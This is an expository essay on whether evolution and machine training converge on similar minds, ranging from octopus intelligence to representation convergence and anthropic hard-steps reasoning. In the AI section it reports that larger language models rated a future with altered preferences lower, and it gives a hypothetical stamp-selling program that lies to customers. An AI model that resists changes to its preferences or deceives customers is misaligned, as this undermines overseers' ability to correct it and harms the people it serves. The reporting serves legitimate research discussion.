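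Octopuses are a more independent case because their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a small worm-like animal with a simple nervous system. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms, and can learn to open jars and find its way through mazes. Most octopuses live alone and die within a year or two, so neither a complicated social life nor a long childhood is necessary for this kind of intelligence.

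Even so, Blount and his co-authors list octopuses among the animals that evolved only once, along with elephants and the human lineage. This doesn't contradict the case for convergence. Flexible problem-solving has evolved several times, but a soft body with eight arms that do much of their own processing has not. If Conway Morris's claim is that evolution tends to produce some animals that learn quickly and solve new problems, crows and octopuses support it. If it is that evolution tends to produce animals with language and cumulative technology, they don't, because neither has them. (Whether such animals are rare in the universe is a further question, and it's harder to answer because the people asking it are among them.)

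Most animals haven't become much more intelligent. A large brain uses a lot of energy, and a clam that filters food from the water has few problems to solve. Evolution therefore converges on intelligence only among animals whose way of life rewards it, and nobody has a good count of the lineages that have lived that way.

### Features that all life might share

Solé and colleagues look for convergence at a much more basic level. Besides the thermodynamic requirements, they propose that life anywhere would probably consist of cells, store its information in chain molecules, have parasites, and make decisions with units that respond only above a threshold. They are particularly impressed by cases where someone worked out a feature of life before biologists observed it.

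The biologist Nikolai Koltsov proposed in 1927 that heredity depends on giant molecules with two strands, each of which serves as a template for a new strand. In 1944 the physicist Erwin Schrödinger suggested that a gene must be as regular as a crystal overall but varied in its details, so that it could carry information. The structure of DNA that James Watson and Francis Crick published in 1953 fitted both descriptions well.

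John von Neumann reached a related result by asking how a machine could build a copy of itself. It needs instructions, but the instructions can't contain a complete copy of themselves, because that copy would have to contain another, and so on forever. He solved this by using the instructions twice. One part of the machine follows them to build a new machine, and another copies them without interpreting them and puts the copy in the new machine. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide.

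These are real successes, but the three men had evidence to work from. Geneticists had known since the 1910s that genes lie in a line along chromosomes, which made a chain molecule a natural guess. The predictions also concerned life on Earth. They show that the design makes sense and that a clever person could think of it, but not that every other design fails. Solé and colleagues consider whether a flat sheet of molecules could store information instead. Chemists have made irregular sheets from two of RNA's bases, though only under contrived conditions, and it's hard to see how anything could reliably read or copy them. That is a good reason to expect chains, but nobody has proved that a sheet can't work.

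Part of the evidence that parasites are likely to evolve comes from simulations. In the 1950s Nils Barricelli ran one of the first, with strings of numbers that could reproduce, mutate and compete, and parasites soon appeared. The ecologist Tom Ray later built Tierra, a virtual world of programs that copy themselves. Ray's first program had 80 instructions. Programs with only 45 soon evolved, which had lost their copying instructions and used those of their neighbours. Later programs resisted these parasites, and then others evolved that exploited the parasites.

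The Santa Fe Institute's summary of the paper, *Sketching E.T. with the fundamental logic of life* (2024), presents the early simulations as a prediction that biologists later confirmed. Biologists had known about parasites for centuries, so the simulations are better described as extra runs of evolution. That makes them more useful in one respect, because Ray's programs inherited nothing from living things and share with them only what Ray built in, such as the ability of one program to read another's instructions. Wherever copying takes resources and others can use the copying equipment, an entity that doesn't have to make its own has an advantage. This argument doesn't depend on chemistry, and it is probably the strongest of the four.

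The model of threshold units comes from Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who described a simplified neuron in 1943. It fires if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … > θ,

where each x is 1 if an input is active and 0 if it isn't, each w is the strength of a connection, and θ is the threshold. With two connections of strength 1, a threshold of 1.5 makes the unit fire only when both inputs are active, and a threshold of 0.5 makes it fire when either is. A connection with a negative strength can make an input prevent firing. By combining such units, we can build any logical circuit.

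Gene networks, colonies of bacteria and ant colonies also respond in this way to combinations of signals. Solé and colleagues suggest that the reason is noise. If a signal passes through many steps and each adds a small error, the errors build up, but a unit that can only be on or off removes them at every step. But McCulloch and Pitts based their model on what physiologists knew about real neurons, so its resemblance to the brain isn't a successful prediction. The other threshold systems are better evidence, though they don't rule out a mind that works with continuous signals.

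Some of the proposed features have evolved independently far more often than others. Bodies with many cells have evolved at least a dozen times on Earth, so it's reasonable to expect them elsewhere once cells exist. But cells and chain molecules, which the rest of biology depends on, have only one known origin, because every known cell and genome descends from the same ancestor. Solé and colleagues call their list a set of conjectures and say that each one still needs a rigorous formulation.

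### Frozen accidents

Some shared features of life are probably leftovers from an early event. Most amino acids can exist in left-handed and right-handed mirror-image forms, but organisms build their proteins almost entirely from the left-handed ones. An organism made from the mirror images of all our molecules would presumably work just as well if its food were mirrored too.

Solé and colleagues compare this kind of choice to what happens when a magnet cools. Let M be the difference between the share of atoms pointing up and the share pointing down. In a simplified model,

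dM/dt = (T_c − T)M − M³,

where T is the temperature and T_c is a critical temperature. Above T_c, any imbalance dies away. Below it, the smallest imbalance grows until M reaches either +√(T_c − T) or −√(T_c − T). If the temperature is 0.25 below critical in the model's units, M ends up at +0.5 or −0.5, depending on which direction happened to be slightly more common at the start. The theory predicts that the magnet will take a side, but not which side. Early chemistry may have amplified a small excess of one kind of molecule in the same way. If so, we should expect life elsewhere to have a handedness, with no reason to expect it to be ours.

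Crick suggested that the genetic code was also a frozen accident. The code matches each of the 64 possible three-letter sequences in a gene to one of 20 amino acids or a stop signal. A mutation that changed the meaning of a common sequence would alter a huge number of proteins at once and almost certainly be fatal, so the code could have stayed the same even if it was arbitrary at first. The exceptions fit this explanation. In human mitochondria, one of the usual stop signals codes for an amino acid, but the mitochondrial genome encodes only 13 proteins, so a change of meaning does much less damage.

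But the genetic code isn't completely arbitrary. Words that differ by one letter often stand for the same amino acid or for similar ones, which limits the damage from mistakes. In 1998 Stephen Freeland and Laurence Hurst compared the real code with a million random alternatives and found only one that limited the damage better by their measure. As Carl Woese had pointed out in 1967, the first cells must have made far more mistakes than modern ones, so a code that tolerated errors would have helped them greatly. Life elsewhere might well have a code that tolerates errors equally well but matches words to amino acids entirely differently.

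A single organ can show both convergence and historical accident. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes with a lens that focuses light onto a sheet of light-sensitive cells. In vertebrates, the nerve fibres run across the front of the sheet and leave through a hole in it, which causes a blind spot. In octopuses, the fibres leave from the back, so there is no blind spot. Optics explains why both animals have a lens, but the position of the fibres depends on how eyes happened to form in their ancestors' embryos.

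## Agents produced by design and by machine training

In early digital cameras, as in the vertebrate eye, the wiring lay in front of the light-sensitive layer and blocked some of the light. Around 2009, manufacturers began to sell ordinary cameras with the wiring behind that layer. As far as anyone knows, no vertebrate lineage has made the equivalent change. Engineers can work on a sensor for years before it functions, whereas every ancestor of a living animal had to survive and breed.

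A designer can cross fitness valleys that would stop natural selection. A designer can also copy a part from an unrelated product, start again from nothing, or add something because it will be useful later.

But design is limited by cost, by what engineers can build, and by what people want. Engineers understood the advantage of turning the sensor over long before 2009, but making the silicon thin enough cost too much for ordinary cameras. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s but never managed to build it. Living material is especially hard to redesign. Solé and colleagues point out that evolution built cells by tinkering, so adding a gene can set off unexpected and even lethal reactions. And an engineer could easily build a robot squirrel programmed to keep a prime number of acorns, but nobody has had much reason to.

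### The orthogonality thesis

In 2012 Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis, because it treats intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles. To see why this is plausible, suppose a program predicts the result of each possible plan and picks the one that yields the most stamps. If a programmer changes one line so that the program counts coins instead, it will search and predict as well as before.

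The thesis has minor exceptions. A very simple agent can't store a very complicated goal, and an agent that wanted above all to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. But the thesis is only about what is possible. It would be equally true if every intelligent machine ever built were devoted to human welfare, or if none were, so we can't use it to predict how common any goal will be.

One argument starts from the fact that agents either evolve or are made by other agents. An agent that is made will want what its makers intended if they succeed, and will most likely be a flawed version of that if they fail. A company that wants a program to sell stamps may get one that sells them by lying to customers, but it is very unlikely to get one that collects acorns. On this view, human needs and engineering mistakes are a better guide to which artificial agents are likely than a list of all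 possible goals.

This argument seems right about which goals are likely, though even a slightly wrong goal can do great harm. The argument also assumes that mistaken goals stay fairly close to the intended ones, and people have little experience of such mistakes in agents cleverer than themselves.

In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Jessica Taylor, one of the researchers who proposed reflective oracles, argues that an agent's intelligence affects its goals but doesn't determine them. One reason is that an agent has to express its goals in concepts, and learning changes its concepts. For example, a medieval doctor whose goal is to balance his patients' four humours can't simply keep that goal once he learns that humours don't exist. He might decide to care about his patients' health or comfort instead, and the discovery doesn't determine which.

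Taylor's point leaves Bostrom's possibility claim mostly intact, because a designer could try to state a goal in terms that will still make sense after new discoveries. But it is a reason not to imagine a process that picks a level of intelligence and then separately picks a goal.

### Training as a generating process

The neural network in a modern AI system computes its output from its input using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights, measures the network's errors on many examples, and repeatedly changes the weights a little to reduce the errors. Engineers choose the examples, the measure of error and the layout of the network, but not the final weights, so nobody sets the system's goals by changing one line of code. Usually a vast number of different sets of weights would do equally well on the examples, so the result also depends on which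 of them training tends to find.

Training tends to find simple functions. A single threshold unit of the kind McCulloch and Pitts described shows one reason. Suppose it has two inputs, each connection has a strength of −1, 0 or 1, and the threshold is −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5. The unit then has 36 possible settings, while there are 16 possible rules for when to fire.

| Rule | Number of such rules | Settings for each |
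|---|---|---|
| Always fire, or never fire | 2 | 12 |
| Fire if exactly one input is active, or the opposite | 2 | 0 |
| Any other rule | 12 | 1 |

Choosing a setting at random would give one of the two simplest rules two thirds of the time. Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis found a similar bias in larger networks in 2019. A network with seven yes-or-no inputs has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible rules, but random weights produce simple ones far more often than complicated ones. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this bias gets stronger as networks get bigger. Engineers often strengthen it deliberately, for example by penalising large weights.

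Training also depends on data that people made. Language models learn to predict human writing, and companies then adjust them using people's judgements of their answers. To predict what people write, a model needs information about what they want, fear and believe. Training is therefore likely to produce agents that resemble people in some respects, but this is no evidence that intelligent agents elsewhere would resemble people too.

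The random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the training examples, also affects how a trained model behaves. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of a language model, differing only in their seeds, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test questions. But on questions like whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Ignoring word order rarely caused errors on the training examples, so chance determined how much each copy relied on word order.

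Huh and his co-authors note that networks with the same architecture, trained from different random seeds, often end up with weights that are compatible once their units are renumbered to match.

### Do networks converge on one picture of the world?

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation. Similar inputs usually get similar lists, so the representation of a cat picture is usually closer to that of another cat picture than to that of a bus picture. According to the platonic representation hypothesis, networks are converging on the same pattern of distances between representations as they improve, because they are all approaching a statistical model of the same reality. Huh and colleagues named the hypothesis after Plato, who compared our sensations to shadows on the wall of a cave.

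Huh and colleagues compared networks by finding, for each item in a set, the ten items closest to it in each network and counting how many appeared on both lists. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks agreed with one another more. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions, giving the pictures to the vision models and the captions to the language models. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score only reached 0.16 out of 1, or an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, against 0.1 by chance. They left open whether this counts as strong agreement.

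"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect the representations in different networks to converge. Fewer representations work well enough for many tasks than for a few, which fits the theorems about what competent agents must know. Bigger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best representation. A bias towards simplicity narrows the choice among representations that work equally well.

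They also proved that convergence happens in an idealised world. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together. With enough data, the similarity between the representations of a and b approaches, apart from a constant,

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ].

If cats and sofas each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 2%, they occur together twice as often as they would by chance, so the value is log 2. This value is the same whether the network sees pictures or reads words, as long as pictures and descriptions correspond one to one. Real pictures and words don't. A sentence can't convey everything about a solar eclipse, and it is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech".

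Koepke, Zverev and colleagues report that several studies in 2025 qualified the hypothesis. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues found that agreement depends on how much information the two kinds of data share. Others found that networks can behave alike even when their representations don't match. Criticism of the original measurements followed in 2026.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Larger networks can represent each picture with a longer list of numbers, and long lists look related by chance when too few pictures are compared. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper networks have more chances of a lucky match. Two networks with 10 layers each have 100 pairs to compare, and two with 50 layers each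 have 2,500.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and found a score c that shuffled data rarely exceeded. They then replaced each real score s by (s − c)/(1 − c), or by zero if s was below c. If c is 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between agreement and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares the whole pattern of similarities at once, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They concluded that networks are converging on which items are close to which, but not on the distances, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

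Even the neighbours that two models share may be only loosely similar. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a car may be any other car, because the set contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the set to 15 million. A vision model could then find cars in the same pose, while a language model found captions about the same make of car. The agreement score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and the score stayed stable only if the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set. Agreement between two models of the same kind held up in the larger sets, so the decline reflects a real difference between pictures and text. The paper also found that the rise in agreement levels off for recent language models.

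Shi, Han and colleagues respond to both criticisms in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026). They argue that the correction for the best pair of layers can remove a trend. In one family of language models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85, and they could predict the drop without comparing the models with anything else. When they fixed the layers in advance, the corrected measure still tended to rise with model size. They therefore consider convergence on the whole pattern an open question. They also attribute at least part of the fall in the 15-million test to the finer scale at which it compares neighbours. Koepke and colleagues say much the same, so the two papers differ mainly over how much fine-scale agreement a claim of convergence requires.

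Another proposal is that networks share the relationships among items but not the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) looks for these relationships partly with minimum spanning trees, which connect all the items using the shortest possible total length of links. But every such tree links each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared, so the tree adds little to a simple count of nearest neighbours.

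Some of the disagreement is about what would count as the same representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can test the hypothesis until its supporters specify this. Almost any two networks will match on a small enough sample if any stretching or rotation is allowed, and almost no networks will match if neither is. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that similarity scores may pick up spurious correlations, and recommends studying how a network uses its representations. By contrast, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

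There is good evidence that vision and language models come to sort the world into similar broad categories, but much weaker evidence that they agree on anything finer. Models also don't always need identical distances between their representations to perform well. A network that compresses pictures and then reconstructs them can stretch one dimension tenfold when compressing and shrink it again when reconstructing, without changing the result. Shi and colleagues proved that in a simple network of this type, the training procedure determines whether separate runs agree on distances.

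These networks are also not independent trials. Like the sabre-toothed mammals, which all started with canine teeth, they have similar starting points. Their makers use similar network designs and chips and overlapping data, and many of them want machines that think as people do. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that this could push networks towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Agreement between vision and language models is better evidence than agreement between two language models, but both kinds of model still learn from data made by people, who took the pictures and wrote the captions.

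### Do larger language models have more consistent preferences?

Language models might converge on goals as well as on representations. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. "Preference" here means a pattern in these answers. They then tried to fit a utility function with some random variation. If outcome x has average utility μ(x) and variance σ²(x), the model should choose x over y with probability

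Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the probability is 84%.

Utility functions fitted larger models' choices better. Choosing at random between each pair of three options produces a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, a quarter of the time, but the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. In open-ended questions, they named the option with the highest fitted utility over 60% of the time. Larger models also had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues attributed to overlapping training data. If that is right, the similarity has a shared origin, like that of the chameleons' tongues, which came from a common ancestor. The researchers also found that larger models gave lower ratings to a future in which their preferences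 had changed, though the models were only answering questions and did nothing to prevent such a change.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the basic test on seven newer models. A utility function fitted to some of their choices predicted 94.4% of the others on average. However, the paper reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour.

The method also hides one kind of inconsistency, because the models had to answer "A" or "B". A model with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album had no way to show it. Mazeika and colleagues took decisive answers as a sign of complete preferences, but a model forced to choose can answer decisively even if it can't compare the options.

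Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) devised a harder test in *Incoherent Values?*. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote three better and three worse versions of each. They compared all seven versions with 30 other outcomes and counted how often a model's chance of choosing the outcome rose or stayed the same with every improvement. These are the results for three sizes of GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning before answering.

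| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the largest was less consistent than the mid-sized one. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models to imitate larger ones, as companies now do, may make the small models' preferences more coherent.

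The scores can mislead, because a single small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure, while a model that chose the outcome every time, however good or bad it was, would pass. The earlier test was also easier in one respect. Three outcomes picked at random from a varied list usually differ widely in value, while neighbouring versions of one outcome differ only slightly and are harder to rank. Larger models could therefore have a clearer ranking overall and still make many mistakes about small differences.

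Some of the inconsistency doesn't look like random error, though. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds cycles that persist when the wording and order of the options stay the same, and concludes that the models' choices reflect more than one ranking. Suppose a model follows each of these rankings a third of the time: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. No utility function of the kind Mazeika and colleagues fitted can produce that pattern, which is more like the voting of a committee than the unsteady judgement of a single agent.

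Models are also inconsistent when they estimate other people's preferences. If someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, they should be willing to pay $10 to swap the second for the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate amounts like these and found that no single utility function could summarise the answers (*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*). This is evidence about the models' judgement, and only indirectly about any preferences of their own.

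Training can make a model's choices fairly consistent without any pressure from money pumps, because most of the writing it learns from treats health as better than illness and peace as better than war. The pressure to be consistent is weaker for rare or closely matched options, because a model usually loses nothing by getting them wrong.

### The agency gap

Solé and colleagues define agency as the capacity to keep oneself in existence. In their cognition spaces, a wide "agency gap" separates artificial systems from living things. An animal that stops acting soon dies, but a program loses little or nothing if it fails, and engineers can copy, pause, reset and restart it.

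They also propose a formula. Let V measure how far a system is from irreversible breakdown, and let J(π) be the total V that it can expect over some period if it follows the policy π. Its agency is then

|∂J/∂π|,

or how much its prospects change when its policy changes. As a rough illustration, suppose a mouse that looks for food has a 90% chance of surviving the month, and a mouse that sits still has none. The choice of policy makes a difference of 90 percentage points. A chess program will still be on its server next month whether it plays well or badly, so for the program the difference is zero.

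Solé and colleagues did not calculate this quantity for the systems on their map. It also gives some odd results. A patient on a ventilator would have almost no agency, however clearly she thought and spoke, and a cow that a farmer feeds would have less than a wild goat. Over several years, even the chess program's survival depends on how it plays, because its owners will replace it if something better becomes available. It's also unclear whether a program's V should describe one running copy or all of them.

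Self-regulating machines have existed since at least the 1940s, when Ashby built the homeostat. Whenever its readings left a set range, it rearranged its own connections at random until the readings returned to that range. But it didn't have to find its own electricity or repair its own parts.

The gap may seem hard to reconcile with the length of tasks AI systems can now complete. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours half the time. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it's hard to say how far newer models exceed this.

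But those 16 hours are the time a skilled person would need for the task, not how long the model runs or could keep itself running. People supply its electricity, replace its broken chips and restart it after a crash. A bacterium can't write code, but it finds its own food and repairs its own membrane. Skill at long tasks might eventually help a system maintain itself, since paying for servers and fixing faults are long tasks too. To test self-maintenance, researchers would have to withdraw human support and measure how long the system lasted.

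Copying also affects which agents become common. An unusual trait in one animal takes many generations to spread through a population. A company can train a model once and run millions of copies, so a quirk from a single random seed could end up in most of the artificial agents people meet.

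## Why the agents we observe are a biased sample

A million chatbots that are copies of one trained model provide no more evidence about what training tends to produce than a single copy would. Biologists have a similar problem, because every known organism descends from one ancestor on one planet.

A single common ancestor doesn't prove that life began only once, though. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) reports an estimate by David Raup and James Valentine that life could have begun at least ten times, with only one lineage surviving. Suppose ten lineages each had a 10% chance of lasting until today. If at least one lasted, the chance that exactly one did would be 59%. Finding one surviving lineage therefore favours a single origin over ten by less than two to one.

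### Designs that left no trace

A design that died out early is easy to miss. *Paulinella chromatophora* is an amoeba that lives on light because its ancestors took in bacteria 90 to 140 million years ago and turned them into parts of their own cells. The ancestors of plants had done the same more than a billion years ago, and biologists widely treated that as a unique event. Mills and colleagues point out that the plant lineage includes over 500,000 species, while only three species of photosynthetic *Paulinella* are known. If those three had lived and died a billion years ago, nobody would know that cells had gained photosynthesis this way twice.

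In 2006, the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij found that innovations which seem to have evolved only once tend to be very old, as we would expect if evidence of the other cases had been lost over time. He also looked at groups that had separately evolved the same innovation more recently. Among those with a fossil record, between half and three quarters had five species or fewer, and groups that small can easily disappear.

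A successful design can also prevent others from appearing. The first bacteria to make oxygen using sunlight may have outcompeted any others that were beginning to do so. By filling the air with oxygen, they also destroyed the conditions in which life had begun. A design can therefore look like a fluke even if something like it was bound to evolve.

### Would we be here either way?

Observers can only find themselves in places that produced observers. Suppose intelligence arises either on 1 planet in 10 or on 1 in a billion, and we start out thinking the two are equally likely. If the universe contains a trillion planets, intelligence arises on about 100 billion of them in the first case and about 1,000 in the second. In both cases, someone will exist to ask how often intelligence arises.

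On one view, our existence therefore can't help us choose between the two hypotheses. Brewer (2008) argues in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* that if only one planet had intelligent life, we would find ourselves on it. This reasoning works only if the universe is large enough. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) includes a separate term for the probability that anybody exists, 1 − exp(−NλT), where λ is the rate at which life arises, T is the time available and N can be read as the number of planets. With a trillion planets, the probability that intelligence arises somewhere is almost exactly 1 under both hypotheses. With only 100 planets, it would be nearly 1 if intelligence arose on 1 planet in 10, but about one in ten million if it arose on 1 in a billion, so our existence would be strong evidence that intelligence is common.

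The self-indication assumption gives a different answer because it weights each possible universe by the number of observers it contains. The first universe has 100 million times as many inhabited planets as the second. If each inhabited planet has about the same number of observers, even odds become odds of 100 million to one in favour of intelligence being common.

*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (Whitmire, 2025) argues that our existence can be evidence for a hypothesis even though we already knew that we exist. An example by the philosopher John Leslie makes this easier to accept. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner, and all of them miss. He wouldn't be there to wonder about it if they had hit him, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose. The usual reply is that the prisoner existed before the shots and might have died, whereas we didn't exist before life began, so we couldn't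 have waited to see whether our planet would produce us.

Both approaches have strange consequences. The self-indication assumption makes it almost certain, without any astronomical evidence, that the universe is enormous or infinite. Under its main rival, the self-sampling assumption, each of us should reason as if we were a random member of the observers who actually exist. Roughly 100 billion people have been born. A random person is 1,000 times more likely to be among the first 100 billion if 200 billion people ever live than if 200 trillion do, so this approach seems to show that humanity will probably end fairly soon. The self-indication assumption cancels that argument because it favors the larger population by the same factor, for having 1,000 times as many observers. Philosophers haven't settled the dispute, and the choice of assumption changes the odds in the earlier example by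 a factor of 100 million.

### Carter's hard steps

We may learn more from when intelligence appeared than from the fact that it did. On Earth it took over 4 billion years, and the brightening Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable for complex life in another one or two billion. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter asked why evolution took about as long as a star lasts, when the two processes seem unrelated.

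If evolution usually produced intelligence much faster than it did on Earth, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. Carter thought it implausible that the typical time for intelligence to evolve just happened to match the lifetime of a star. He concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts. If so, most planets never produce it, and the few that do must produce it before their star dies.

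In Carter's model, intelligence requires several hard steps, meaning steps that would usually take longer than the time available. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) gives the example of throwing two sixes in a row. The chance is about 24% with a dozen throws, so the step is hard, but with 300 throws success is almost certain.

The model makes a surprising prediction about timing. Suppose a burglar has an hour to open two safes, one after the other, by trying combinations at random. The first usually takes 10 hours and the second 1,000, so he nearly always fails. But when he succeeds, he spends about 20 minutes on each safe on average and has about 20 minutes left. This is because each safe is about equally likely to open in any minute he works on it during the hour, so their difficulty affects how often he succeeds but hardly affects when.

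In general, if all n hard steps happen within a window of length T, the average time of step number r is

rT / (n + 1).

The gap after the last step is, on average, as long as the gaps between steps. We can therefore estimate the number of hard steps by dividing the whole window by the time remaining and subtracting one.

| Time remaining (billions of years) | Whole window (billions of years) | Estimated number of hard steps |
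|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | about 5 |
| 1.8 | 6.2 | 2 or 3 |

The first row is close to what Carter assumed in 1983. By 2007 he had accepted that only about a billion years remained, and he proposed five hard steps, or six if life began on Mars. His candidates were the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction, large animals and humans. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) argues that complex life may last longer, which would mean fewer hard steps. It adds that even one hard step can be improbable enough to make intelligence extremely rare. We can't use the spacing of the steps to estimate how hard they are.

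The spacing of the proposed steps is also weak evidence that they were hard. Mills and colleagues list five popular candidates and find an average gap of 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion years. For five hard steps, the model predicts a standard deviation of about 0.7 billion years, so the candidates are more evenly spaced than we should expect. People may have chosen them partly because they were well spread out.

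### How rare would that make intelligence?

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, tried to estimate how hard the steps were. They chose up to four transitions and initially assumed that the typical time for each was equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude from about five minutes to ten billion billion years. They then updated on the dates in the fossil record, taking into account that we could only have observed a history in which every step finished in time.

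The table gives the probability, before and after this update, that an Earth-like planet's chance of completing all the steps is above a certain level.

| Steps included | Chance above 1% | Chance above 1 in 10¹² | Chance above 1 in 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% → 2.6% | 66% → 25% | 94% → 68% |
| Life, cells with nuclei, intelligence | 27% → 0.2% | 51% → 6% | 84% → 30% |
| The same three and sex | 18% → 0.03% | 39% → 1.4% | 71% → 11% |

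The fossil dates make very fast steps unlikely, because a step that usually takes a million years would hardly ever take a billion. But they can't rule out very slow steps, because a step that typically takes a trillion years and one that typically takes a billion billion years would leave nearly the same record on the planets where both happened in time.

The evidence therefore suggests that the steps were not quick, but the claim that they are astronomically rare depends mostly on the starting assumptions. With three steps, the researchers would give at least a 10% probability to intelligence arising on more than one in ten Earth-like planets only if they assumed that no step typically takes more than about 40 billion years. They consider that limit unrealistically low. They also found that the self-indication assumption reverses their result and makes fast steps likely.

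A typical red dwarf shines for about a trillion years, some 200 times as long as Earth's habitable window. The chance of completing n hard steps grows as the nth power of the time available, so a red dwarf's planet would have 40,000 times Earth's chance with two steps and 1.6 billion times with four. Since we orbit a different kind of star, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues offer the testable prediction that something makes the planets of red dwarfs at least 10,000 times less suitable for intelligent life.

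### Was Earth ready any earlier?

Mills and colleagues propose instead that none of the steps is hard. On their account, each step happened fairly soon after conditions allowed it, and intelligence came late because the planet took billions of years to become suitable.

Oxygen is the main example. There was almost none in the air for roughly the first half of Earth's history, and it reached near-modern levels only about 400 million years ago. People need at least 53% to 59% of today's level to live somewhere permanently, so they could have lived on Earth for only the last 9% of its history. Fires need more, about 88% of today's level, and it is hard to see how an industrial civilisation could develop without fire.

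Carter had already considered this objection and replied that living things had produced the oxygen, so its rise could itself be a hard step or the result of one. Mills and his co-authors answer that once bacteria had begun to release oxygen, its build-up may have been only a matter of time. They don't claim to have refuted Carter, and they accept that if the build-up was improbable, a version of the hard-steps model would still hold, with geological steps instead of biological ones.

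Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version of their model in which the last two steps couldn't begin until there was enough oxygen. This made faster steps more plausible, but the model still assigned over 60% of the probability to rates at which fewer than one planet in 10¹² would produce intelligence. That result depends on the same starting assumptions as before.

The alternative also has to explain why the planet's development took about as long as the Sun lasts. In *How Rare Are Extraterrestrial Civilizations and When Did They Emerge?*, the astrophysicist Mario Livio argued that the match between the two timescales doesn't necessarily mean that civilisations are rare. The two could be linked if the build-up of a planet's ozone layer depends on its star. Even a chance match isn't very improbable. If the time a planet needs could be anything from a million to a trillion years, with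 each order of magnitude equally likely, it would fall within a factor of two of a given star's lifetime about one time in ten.

### Did life start early because it starts easily?

If intelligence needs billions of years to evolve, only planets where life began early will have observers. Those observers would see an early start even if life rarely begins, so life's appearance soon after Earth had oceans may not show that it starts easily.

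Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, calculated how strongly life's early start suggests that life arises easily. In their optimistic case, life took 0.2 billion years to appear and could have taken up to 3 billion and still left time for us. If life is very likely to arise, an early start is almost certain. If it is very unlikely, then given that it arose in time for us, it was equally likely to do so at any point in those 3 billion years, so the chance of an early start is 0.2/3, or 1 in 15. An early start is therefore at most 15 times as likely if life arises easily as it is if life rarely arises. With more cautious dates, that ratio falls to 1.1.

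Someone who began by thinking the odds were a million to one against easy life would still put them at about 67,000 to one against. Spiegel and Turner concluded that the answer depends mainly on what we believed beforehand.

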